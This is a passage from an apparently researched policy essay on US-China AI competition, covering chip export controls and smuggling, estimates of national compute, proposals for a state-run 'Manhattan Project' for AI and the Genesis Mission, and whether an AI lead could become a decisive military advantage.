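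Huang's main concern was that the controls were helping Nvidia's rivals. Huawei had just had a record year, and Nvidia had lost a large share of the world's second-largest computing market. He argued that Huawei, with its home market to itself, could grow until Chinese developers wrote their models for its chips first. Since China publishes more open models than any other country, the best open models available to developers in India, Africa and the Middle East would then run best on Chinese hardware. He said it would be "a horrible outcome for our nation" if DeepSeek launched on Huawei first. Patel doubted that customers would be locked in for long, given that Anthropic runs its models on three different makes of chip. He added that Tesla and Apple had sold China excellent products without stopping it from building its own. He also thought Huang was contradicting himself by claiming both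 that Nvidia would beat Huawei because its chips were better and that China would manage just as well without them. Huang saw no contradiction, because buyers who can't get better chips will use the ones they can get.

When Patel asked Huang to admit that selling compute had a potential downside, Huang answered with the downside of giving up the market. At another point he said that of course Nvidia would be sending China compute, and asked, "So what?" So they agreed that the sales would give China more compute but disagreed about how much that would matter.

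The uranium analogy works against Patel, who proposed it. If compute had a threshold, as bomb material does, and China were already past it, another shipment would change little, which is Huang's position. Patel said he was not claiming a threshold and that any additional compute helps. This difference from uranium strengthens the case for restricting sales to a country that already has many chips, but it also means that any single sale does less harm than the comparison with nuclear weapons implies.

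### How much compute China has

Huang told Patel that China's compute was enormous and that the United States had 100 times more than anywhere else. The best estimates of the American advantage are far lower. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* finds that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes. That is a ratio of about seven to one, and Dan Wang gives the same figure in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. The gap is still growing, since the American share of new compute reached 78% in the first half of 2026, as 何 reports. China has about 18% of the chips by number, but many are weaker models. If China's total compute grew at the worldwide average rate, it would take about 20 months to reach the current American level.

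Huang also said that Huawei had shipped "millions" of chips, far more than Anthropic has. Cottier and Bye cite estimates that Huawei had sold 907,000 of its Ascend 910C chips and 600,000 of the older 910B by the end of March 2026, or about 1.5 million in total. They rate a 910C at 0.76 of an H100, so the 910Cs sold equal about 690,000 H100s. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts OpenAI alone at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Anthropic had much less than OpenAI at the end of 2025, so Huang may have been right about Anthropic, but his count exaggerates how much compute Huawei sold.

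By the same figures, the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times the compute of the Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. Matching it would take about 1.5 million 910Cs, more than Huawei had sold to all its customers by March. China could probably find the electricity for such a site, but Huawei could not yet have supplied the chips. Cottier and Bye expect the campus to remain far behind Colossus until at least 2028.

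Huawei's prospects depend heavily on memory. Epoch AI expects the company to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and around 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. Huang insisted that China had plenty of an older type of memory. He also expected Chinese manufacturers to move beyond 7 nanometres. If they do so quickly, these forecasts will prove too low.

National totals can mislead, however, because no developer uses a whole country's chips. *Why America Wins*, a 2025 forecast by AI Futures Project, argues that what matters is the compute a country concentrates in a single project. At that time Google had about 15% of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5–10% and DeepSeek barely 1%. By Epoch AI's estimates, China had the equivalent of roughly two million H100s at the end of 2025. If the government had pooled all of them, it would have had a little more than OpenAI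 has. To do this, it would have had to take chips from every Chinese company and service that relied on them, and link machines of different makes across the country. Huang's point about pooling still holds for a single urgent project, such as one model for finding software flaws.

RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) similarly argues that the controls affect a whole ecosystem of companies more than they affect any one training run. China can therefore produce a few excellent models but lack the compute to run them for everyone who wants to use them. On this evidence, a chip shortage is more likely to limit how many AI systems China can operate than to prevent it from building a particular one.

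### What export controls have achieved

Export controls are one reason Chinese developers are short of compute, but another is that they have less money, as Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* points out. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, whereas Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Even without the controls, Chinese companies would probably have bought fewer chips than American ones. The controls do more to explain why Chinese companies cannot make up the difference with domestic chips, since Huawei lacks access to the best manufacturing and memory.

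RAND judges that the controls have substantially slowed China's progress in AI and semiconductors but not stopped it, and that they would have done more if officials had acted faster. Chips well suited to running models kept reaching China for months after warnings. Huang says that the controls have accelerated China's own chip industry. He may be right about that too, because a protected market helps Huawei even while the lack of EUV machines holds it back. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), which favours protecting the American lead, also warns that China's investments could eventually create a supply chain beyond American control. So far, Huawei's gains have made up for only a small part of what China cannot buy.

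Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the compute in the country. Nuclear inspectors would not accept that share of a country's material arriving unrecorded, or an estimate of it with a fivefold range. Some of the evidence for smuggling comes from trade records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. According to City Journal, the hardware seized in a single smuggling case is often worth more than the yearly enforcement budget of the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls.

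Smuggling and renting can be hard to tell apart. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, rented computing power in Southeast Asia to Chinese customers, and American authorities suspect it of also diverting Nvidia chips to China. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), the Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, but Nvidia didn't stop selling to the company until June 2025. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation. Huang resigned in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. Nvidia's board brought him back 11 days later, saying it had received input from senior levels of the US government. In early December he told Congress that Nvidia had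 broken no trade laws, according to ChinaTechNews' *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026).

Renting in itself was legal for years, because the controls applied to shipping a chip, not to using it from abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule in force since 19 November, closes much of this gap. A seller now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than the 12-million-unit limit to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already serve such customers on that scale have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The limit applies to the combined total across linked data centres, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting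 a customer's work between them.

The rule also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of diversion, though American companies operating there are exempt if the seller reports the sale. It formally ends a Biden-era worldwide licensing system that the government never enforced, along with the export classification for model weights. Because of an executive order on wording, the rule uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", so the term is not limited to AI that far exceeds people. It is too early to know how well the rule works. Officials will have to find out who owns each customer and how much compute it rents, which is harder than checking a shipment.

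The H200 sales that started the quarrel have been small. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, pressed his staff to speed up approvals, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. In July he told Congress that very few of the chips had reached China (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). By then Beijing was also holding up sales. The first deliveries arrived in August under Chinese import licences, and buyers had to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland (James 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Several large internet companies got about 10,000 chips each. On 17 November Nvidia said that it had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the previous quarter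 and had stopped shipping them, but it did not explain why.

Reuters also reported that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports. That number seems inconsistent with the sales figure, since $2.4 billion would buy only about 80,000 chips at $30,000 each. If the number is right, Beijing was holding back enough chips to increase China's compute at the end of 2025 by nearly a third. This is evidence against both Amodei's and Huang's arguments. A government that saw the chips as Amodei did would probably have let them in. Huang had argued that selling to China would keep its developers on American hardware, but Beijing limited the purchases to become less dependent on that hardware.

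The decisions in Washington have been political as well. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict sales to Megaspeed, and Trump suggested that the commerce secretary might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule. The government was loosening the controls in January and tightening them by November. Because chips go out of date quickly, controls that change this often could lose much of their effect even if every licence officer did the job well. The United States can keep China's compute well below its own as long as it keeps up the effort, but it has not been able to stop China from getting enough to build advanced models.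 Premise 1 therefore holds only in that weaker form.

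## What a Manhattan Project for AI would cost and who would run it

In July 2025 Berg and Ho worked out how much compute the United States could gather if it spent as heavily on AI as it did on the atomic bomb. In their scenario, the federal government starts the project, private companies' AI resources go into a single pool, and spending on compute reaches the share of national income that the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme took at its peak. They assumed the money and political support would be there and asked what the supply of chips and electricity would allow. They did not recommend or predict such a project.

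### From national income to a training run

Spending on the Manhattan Project peaked at 0.4% of gross domestic product, which would be about $122 billion a year today. NASA's spending during Apollo peaked at 0.8%, which would be $244 billion, though Apollo itself accounted for only about half of the agency's spending. Berg and Ho used the larger sum and assumed three years of spending at that rate.

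A dollar spent on H100s buys about 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations a second. Berg and Ho kept back a fifth of the money for costs other than hardware and assumed that a dollar would buy 30% more computing each year. Their training run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, with the chips at 40% of their rated speed. They also doubled the result, because chips work about twice as fast when each number takes up 8 bits instead of 16. This gives

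$244 billion × 0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ × 8.64 million × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations

They then checked this against Nvidia's sales. If sales kept growing on trend and American buyers kept their share, the country would have the equivalent of about 27 million H100s by the end of 2027. Together, these could complete a training run of about 3 × 10²⁹ operations. The headline estimate, 2 × 10²⁹, lies between the two results. It is about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4 and 500 times that used for Grok 3.

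The two methods give similar results because companies were already on course to spend on the scale of the Apollo program. In this scenario, the government adds little to the total and mainly directs everyone's chips to the same model.

Berg and Ho estimate that the project would need 7.4 gigawatts of power, which is more than New York City's average demand and slightly more than the largest nuclear power station can produce. This looks low, because 27 million actual H100s would need about 38 gigawatts, including cooling. Berg and Ho assume that chips become 40% more efficient each year, but at that rate every chip, including the first ones bought, would have to be almost five years ahead of the H100 to bring demand down to 7.4 gigawatts. If the average chip were three years ahead, the project would need about 14 gigawatts.

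Berg and Ho thought a determined government could find the power. Since 2021, the gas-fired capacity planned in America for 2027 had grown by 8.8 gigawatts, with many of the new plants meant for data centres anyway. Enough gas capacity for the project might cost about $8 billion, far less than the chips. Officials could speed up construction under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government move its own orders to the front of the queue. They could also requisition electricity from plants near the big sites already under way in Abilene, Texas, and Homer City, Pennsylvania, which would take around 2% of Texas's generating capacity and 6% of Pennsylvania's. If the real demand is nearer 14 gigawatts, the planned gas plants would not be enough, and Berg and Ho's conclusion that chips would run short before electricity becomes much less certain.

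An earlier Epoch AI study examined whether training runs could keep growing fourfold a year and reach about this size by the end of the decade. A national project would get there by the end of 2027, about two years sooner by Berg and Ho's estimate. Roughly half of that gain would come from pooling all the compute under one organisation, which would give the largest project four or five times as much, or about a year's normal growth.

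Several things could delay the project. A war over Taiwan might persuade Washington to start it, but would also cut off most of the chips. Government buying on this scale would push up prices. More money would also do little to shorten the months of trial runs needed before a very large training run.

### How the estimate has held up

Five technology companies spent over $400 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, and the International Energy Agency expected 75% more in 2026. That forecast looks about right. Fitzgerald (2026) reports in *Follow the CAPEX* that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta alone spent over $210 billion between July and September 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They expect to spend $720–740 billion for the year.

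That is about 2.4% of American GDP, six times the Manhattan Project's share in its peak year. At the third-quarter rate, the four companies spend the full cost of the Manhattan Project, adjusted for inflation, about every two weeks. These comparisons somewhat overstate American AI spending, because the companies' totals are worldwide and include things like Amazon's warehouses. Even if only half the money went to AI in the United States, that half would still be three times the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP.

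The chips have arrived early too. Epoch AI's later estimates imply that the United States had the equivalent of about 14 million H100s at the end of 2025. If the American stock has since grown at the worldwide rate of 3.3 times a year, it passed 27 million around the middle of 2026, a year and a half before Berg and Ho's date. The comparison is rough, because Berg and Ho projected their 27 million from Nvidia's sales, while the later estimates include other makers' chips.

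But nobody has pooled the chips. OpenAI has about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. If it stopped serving customers and put every chip into one 100-day run, it could do about 1.2 × 10²⁸ operations on Berg and Ho's assumptions, or 6% of the national project's run. A government that wanted the other 94% would have to take chips from competing developers, cloud customers and services that people already pay for. Berg and Ho don't estimate what that would cost, though it may be the largest cost for a government considering such a project in late 2026.

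More public money might not buy many more chips. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its planned spending for the year by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered data centre capacity late. When suppliers can't keep up with demand, a new buyer with a high priority rating mostly delays other buyers' orders.

### The Genesis Mission

The closest thing to an official Manhattan Project for AI is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump ordered on 24 November 2025. *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), the order as printed in the Federal Register, says the country is in a race for technological dominance and calls for "a historic national effort, comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project".

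The order's instructions are more modest than its language. The Department of Energy must build an "American Science and Security Platform", which would give researchers shared access to government supercomputers, scientific data, AI models and automated laboratories. The department had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges, in fields such as nuclear energy, biotechnology and semiconductors. It had 90 days to identify the computers it could use, 120 days to choose the first data and models, 240 days to review its robotic laboratories, and 270 days to try to demonstrate the platform on at least one challenge. The order does not mention AGI, take over private companies' chips or give data centres priority access to electricity.

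The Genesis Mission also came with no money. Most of its duties apply only "subject to available appropriations", meaning whatever Congress provides. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025) describes a plan to draw on 17 national laboratories and about 40,000 scientists, engineers and technicians, nearly all of whom already had other work. The goal is to double the productivity of American science within a decade.

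According to the think tank IFP's *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission*, the Department of Energy first awarded $320 million to develop the mission's platform and invited bids for another $294 million to work on the challenges. Most of this money came from the department's ordinary research budget. A 2025 budget law added $150 million for civilian work and $115 million for the agency that looks after nuclear weapons.

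The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence and Quantum FY 2027 Congressional Justification* requests much more for the 2027 fiscal year, $1.2 billion for a new office to run the mission and pay for supercomputers. According to the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*, the administration took that sum from the Office of Science, the department's main funder of basic research. The House bill gave the new office nothing and raised the Office of Science's budget instead. Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, reports that the Senate also rejected the request and that a Senate draft in November capped the mission's funding at about $468 million across three offices. Congress had not passed a final budget by early December.

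| | Dollars a year | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project's peak year, scaled to today | $122 billion | 0.4% |
| NASA's peak year, scaled to today | $244 billion | 0.8% |
| Planned capital spending of four companies, 2026 | $720–740 billion | about 2.4% |
| Request for the Genesis office, 2027 | $1.2 billion | 0.004% |
| Senate draft for Genesis, 2027 | $0.47 billion | 0.0015% |

The administration asked for $1.2 billion, which the four companies spend in about twelve hours. The request is a hundredth of the Manhattan Project's peak share, and Congress looks likely to provide less than half of it.

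The White House has announced larger sums. In July 2026, *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) listed commitments from more than 15 agencies, for purposes ranging from childhood cancer research to the design of nuclear weapon components. The total covers research awards and funding opportunities, but the announcement does not say when the money will be spent or separate new money from existing budgets. Companies have promised another $2.5 billion, mostly as computing time and access to their models. In the 1940s, by contrast, the government paid companies to build what it needed.

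The Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026) counts 297 research projects at 369 institutions for the mission, and the first of its new supercomputers, Lux, went into service in under a year. Darío Gil, who runs the mission, told Wilkinson that it is "limited by funding" and will take a decade. He disputes reports that his office is diverting research money to it (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). But the 2027 request would have moved research money to the mission, so the scientists' worry was reasonable.

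The Institute for Progress (IFP) supports the Genesis Mission but thinks it is spread too thin, since the Manhattan Project had one goal while Genesis began with 26 and had 33 by November 2026. IFP also doubts that the Department of Energy should try to lead in computing at all when industry spends so much more. Genesis is a fairly small programme for using AI in science. It isn't the start of a government race to AGI, so people who fear such a race have little reason to object to it.

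### The case for putting the state in charge

If AI development already has enough money, a state-led programme has to offer something that companies can't. Its supporters' best candidate is protection against theft. A model's weights fit into a few terabytes, so anyone with full access to the file, including a rival country, can copy in hours what cost billions to train.

*Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (Tschirhart and Stockton, 2025) describes what preventing the theft would take, using a scale of five security levels from the research organisation RAND. The scale runs from SL1, which keeps out hobbyists, to SL5, which would stop the best state spying operations. These operations may have more than a thousand people and years to work. While hackers attack the network, their colleagues recruit employees, tamper with hardware on its way to the site, or measure a building's power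 use and electromagnetic emissions for clues about the model inside. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND work, thinks a Manhattan Project for AI would need SL5.

He would keep the weights in sealed buildings like those where the American government handles its most secret files, with thick walls, armed guards and computers cut off from outside networks. The project would also have to trace where its components came from to rule out hidden back doors. Staff would face background checks that can take months or years, followed by continual monitoring. After Edward Snowden leaked its files in 2013, the National Security Agency began requiring two authorised people to approve risky actions. A company could adopt many of these measures, but it cannot run its own counter-espionage service, and it loses customers to competitors if caution slows it down.

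Secrecy would make it harder to hire researchers. By some measures nearly half of top AI researchers come originally from China, and many of them might not get clearance. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, told Tschirhart and Stockton that engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would work at a startup instead. Nevo answers that most employees never need to read the full weights, so the strictest rules would apply only to small groups. This makes SL5 more practical, but it also weakens the case for a state takeover, because a private company could apply the same rules to a small group. Guards and vetting also would not protect a model once it is in use. Nevo says there is no reliable way to connect a model to the internet and ensure that nobody can extract its secrets through its answers. A government could avoid this by keeping its model off the internet, but then few people could use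 it.

The second argument is that only the government could make American developers combine their efforts. They now train rival models on separate sets of chips and repeat much of each other's work. Berg and Ho's figures put the gain from combining at about a year. How much a year matters depends on how long a lead lasts and what a country can do with it. But the estimate leaves out the benefits of competition. Several developers trying different methods are less likely to miss a good one than a single project committed to one plan.

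Some supporters also want public control. Gibbons's concern about the power of company heads supports this, since elected officials would at least answer to voters. But her comparison with presidential launch authority shows that a government decision can still rest with one person.

### The case against

In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2025 article for the law and security publication *Lawfare*, Chessen and Martell argue that democracy depends on spreading power out, while a secret military project would concentrate it in a few hands. Chessen is a former diplomat at RAND, and Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, so neither is hostile to a strong American position in AI.

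They also think the public would stop trusting the technology. Their example is nuclear power, which by their count has caused 11 deaths in the United States in 70 years but lost public support because people associated it with bombs and radiation. People who distrust AI would use it less and demand heavier regulation, so the country would benefit less from it. High construction costs also held nuclear power back, so the example is weaker evidence than they suggest. But it is plausible that people would distrust a model from a secret military laboratory.

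Chessen and Martell also warn that a contest in giant construction projects suits China, which planned 150 new reactors between 2020 and 2035 and adds generating capacity five times as fast as the United States. They would prefer a public, civilian programme modelled on Apollo, at a similar cost of around $100 billion a year. It would help small firms adopt AI, fund research that companies neglect, including work on safety, and expand the energy supply, especially nuclear power.

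This is an argument against secrecy and military control more than against state involvement. An Apollo programme for AI would be at least as large as a Manhattan Project. Chessen and Martell concede that the most expensive models will become national assets that need protection from theft, so part of their open programme would have to be closed. NASA managed a similar mixture, but a spy could not copy a working rocket onto a hard drive, as one could an AI model.

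Another objection is that a technology can be strategically important without being nationalised. In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that the national security agencies would take over AI research and the main data centres to keep their secrets from China. Critics replied that the same reasoning would have predicted a Manhattan Project for electricity. Armies can't fight without electricity, steel or computers, yet private firms make nearly all of these and the government is one customer among many. A stealth bomber contains ordinary metals and electronics, and the Air Force protects it by keeping the design and the last steps of production secret. Nuclear weapons are unusual in that the government oversees almost the whole supply chain. On this view, an AI model resembles electricity, and its military value comes from the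 secret data and tools that the armed forces add to it.

Aschenbrenner's defenders answer that electricity never had a single hard step that one country could deny to another. They say AI does, because training a model requires chips and an enormous cluster, and a rival who steals the weights can skip that step. They add that an AI able to do almost any task on request would be much closer to a finished weapon than electricity is. Both points are fair, and the second grows stronger as models need less help from people. But they show only that the government will want a say in an AI company's important decisions, which it could get by offering the company protection from foreign spies in return.

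AI's origins in private business are another obstacle to a state programme. Tooze stresses these origins in his October 2026 column and traces them to the years after the Cold War, when research spending shifted from the state to companies. He acknowledges that companies also profited from the nuclear age. The United States spent about $5.5 trillion on nuclear arms between 1940 and 1996, in 1990s dollars, and contractors worked hard to keep Washington alarmed so that it would keep paying. But the state was the buyer and set the goals. Today businesspeople with large conflicts of interest make the main decisions about AI, and when the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic call for regulation, many people suspect them of trying to protect their market.

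Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, a newsletter post about the column, relays a colleague's point that Roosevelt cancelling the Manhattan Project would not have moved the stock market, whereas a halt to AI investment in 2026 could bring down the American economy. A government in that position finds it hard to slow the companies down. Taking them over would be nearly as hard, because investors have paid for the chips expecting to sell what they produce.

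Private companies developed advanced AI, but it is still an open question who should be in charge from now on. The original Manhattan Project also relied on industrial contractors, and a government can regulate, buy from or even seize a business it did not create. The Commission itself recommended multiyear contracts with AI and cloud companies, far short of nationalisation. Such contracts could require SL5 security without the government owning any chips. But the weights would stay with companies whose investors want the models on sale as soon as possible, and Nevo does not know how to protect models that are on sale.

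## How a lead in AI could become a military advantage

A country with more compute than its rivals will probably have better AI, but better AI alone doesn't let it tell them what to do. Premise 2 requires a decisive strategic advantage, one that works even against nuclear-armed rivals. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a state with this advantage as able to neutralise any adversary quickly, with little or no loss to itself, and then maintain the resulting world order. A new weapon that worked for a month before rivals found a defence would give only an ordinary military edge, unless its owner used the month to disarm them.

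In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that a country that falls behind in stealth aircraft or hypersonic missiles can make up for it with other strengths. He thinks nothing could make up for a lack of superintelligence.

### From compute to coercion

The usual argument has five steps. More compute produces AI that can do AI research. This AI speeds up work on its successors, and the leader pulls further ahead. The leader then has its AI invent weapons or cyber tools that rivals can't counter. Finally, the leader disarms those rivals, or makes them give in by convincing them that it could disarm them. Amadori and colleagues call this the dominance doctrine and point out that it assumes people will keep control of the AI throughout. Researchers who expect people to lose control accept much of the rest of the argument but think no country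 would end up with an advantage. Others expect AI to take over a great deal of human work without giving any state a military technology that beats all the others.

Aschenbrenner's main example of what a technological lead can do is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, yet the American-led coalition destroyed it in a ground war of 100 hours. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. He attributes this lopsided outcome to a lead of 20 to 30 years in technologies such as guided weapons and sensors. He argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because AI would fit a century of military progress into less than a decade.

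Suppose that AI makes the leader's military research s times faster, and that a follower gets equally good AI L years later. By then the leader has gained

(s − 1) × L years

of research at the old pace. A century of progress in a decade means that s is 10, so a three-year lead would be worth 27 years, about the gap in the Gulf War. A one-year lead would be worth only nine. Seven months, the average by which Chinese models trailed in Epoch AI's earlier count, would be worth about five years, and stretching that to 20 would take a 35-fold speed-up. Aschenbrenner's comparison therefore works at the upper end of his own range, or if research speeds up far more than tenfold.

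The Gulf War also makes technology look more decisive than it is. The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in 1996 that the coalition's weapons were so devastating partly because Iraqi units made basic mistakes, such as preparing their positions badly. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and Saddam Hussein stayed in power for twelve years after the war.

A country with better weapon designs also has to manufacture the weapons in large numbers. Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to do this and thinks economic growth could reach tens of percent a year. If two economies started out the same size and one grew at 30% a year while the other grew at 3%, the first would be about a quarter larger after one year and ten times the size after a decade. A country with a short lead would therefore have to rely on weapons that need little manufacturing. Aschenbrenner seems to accept this, since his examples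 for a lead of only months are hacking, limited drone swarms that threaten a rival's leaders, and biological weapons.

RAND's version of the argument is more cautious. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) described to a Senate subcommittee five problems from a paper he wrote with his colleague Joel Predd. AGI might suddenly give one country a "wonder weapon", or shift the balance of power more gradually. It might help non-experts build dangerous weapons, or act on its own outside human control. The pursuit of AGI might also make the world less stable, whatever AGI turned out to do.

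The wonder weapon is the closest of these to premise 2. Mitre's example is a "splendid first cyber strike" that leaves the victim completely unable to strike back in cyberspace. The victim would still have its nuclear missiles, so even this weapon might not be decisive. On the more gradual shift, Mitre cites the political scientist Michael Horowitz, whose work on military innovation suggests that adopting a technology matters more than being first to invent it. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, similarly argues in the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security* by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) that AI's effect on the armed forces depends mostly on how well they absorb it.

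In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei asked readers to imagine a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", whose 50 million inhabitants are each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and think ten times as fast as people. Like Aschenbrenner, he worries that each generation of AI could build the next and make the leader very hard to catch. By June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he was imagining 100 million geniuses, with 10 million each working on military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research and intelligence. He wrote that a nation three years behind could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. Taken literally, that is a gap of some 500 years, which a three-year lead could produce only if AI made research about 170 times faster.

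### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

All three versions depend on AI doing research much faster than people can, and the laboratories have given conflicting accounts of how much AI speeds up research. In October 2026, according to Decrypt, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Yet in an interview published on 29 November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

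These statements may conflict less than they seem to. The News International uses "recursive self-improvement" to mean AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. That help could contribute a lot to each new model without changing the overall pace of progress, if improvements are also getting harder to find. The dominance doctrine, however, depends on an AI that does nearly all of this work itself.

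Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that AI is already speeding up the company's work, but that an AI able to design and develop its own successor does not exist yet and is not inevitable. In May, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance that a model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Anthropic knows its own research better than outsiders do, but it also benefits commercially when people believe its models are powerful.

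AI can write most of a company's code without greatly speeding up its progress, because coding is only part of the work. If AI does a share f of a project instantly and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project goes 1 ÷ (1 − f) times faster. Doing half the work instantly only doubles the speed, and a tenfold speed-up requires AI to do 90% of it. Training runs and experiments still take time on scarce chips, however quickly the code is written. Supporters of the dominance doctrine reply that AI could also design better chips and speed up their production, according to Amadori and colleagues. That would help eventually, but new chip factories take years to build.

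Outside evidence also suggests that AI still needs people for much research. Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and concluded that AI could not yet automate the organisation (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

In October, no developer's scores were pulling away from the rest, which suggests that self-improvement had not yet produced a runaway leader. Mantell and Stewart report that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had tied Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's index and that Google was closer to the top than at any time since February. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place. Public scores leave out unreleased models, so one company could pull ahead before anyone outside it noticed.

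Faster AI research would not necessarily speed up weapons research. Pruet and colleagues found very few measurements of AI's effect on science and no sound way to project it. They contrast Microsoft's chief executive, who wants to fit the next 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25, with critics who fear that AI could slow science. If an AI makes good predictions from a wrong theory, researchers might keep using that theory for longer.

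Pruet and colleagues also leave open whether a country with ten times a rival's compute would make discoveries decisively faster. If AI improves gradually as compute grows, the American advantage of about seven to one over China produces more and better research of a familiar kind. Aschenbrenner's argument depends on ability jumping at some threshold, so that the first country to cross it could have a capability its rivals entirely lack.

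### Software flaws and weak ciphers

The best evidence for the fourth link, from better AI to new weapons, comes from cyberspace. Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious security flaws, and Amodei cites it as proof that AI models are now tools of national strategic consequence. That seems right, because a government that had found the same flaws in secret could have used them to break into computers around the world, including those of its rivals' armed forces.

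Finding a software flaw is only the start of a cyberattack. The attacker has to write code that exploits it and get the code onto the right machines, which may have no connection to the internet. The code then has to stay hidden until the attacker needs it, and it stops working once the owner of the software repairs the flaw. A military attacker also wants a predictable effect, such as a radar network that stays down for the six hours of an air raid, and a flaw in a common operating system doesn't guarantee that.

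Defenders can use the same models to look for flaws and fix them. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei accepts that attack and defence may be fairly well balanced in cyberspace, but he expects the balance to fail if one country's AI is much stronger than everyone else's. It is unclear how much stronger it would have to be. According to Mantell and Stewart, the best open-weight model now scores about the same on cybersecurity as the best closed models did six or seven months ago, so a rival's defenders may not be far behind.

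On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the American government first, and they did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods. They said they saw no immediate threat to the public and that the weaknesses did not affect the newer American standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record.

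This is stronger evidence than Mythos that AI can make discoveries of military value. A programmer can repair a flaw in one piece of software, but a weakness in a cipher affects everything that relies on it, and replacing a cipher everywhere takes years. A state that kept such a weakness secret might read its rivals' messages or send them forged ones. Allied codebreakers read German messages in the Second World War, which helped greatly, but the Allied armies still had to win the war. Since the companies named no algorithms, outsiders cannot tell whether any military system depends on them. Two competing companies made the discovery independently, so a country that finds such a weakness cannot assume that it is the only one to know.

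Neither case required superintelligence. In a 2025 ChinaTalk interview, *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, Danzig argued that relying on a future "messianic" AGI instead of today's "spiky" breakthroughs (strong abilities in a few areas) is a strategic error. The evidence from 2026 supports him. AI has given its leading developers a real advantage in finding weaknesses in software and ciphers, but there is no sign so far that it lets one country overpower another.

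### Whether AI could prevent nuclear retaliation

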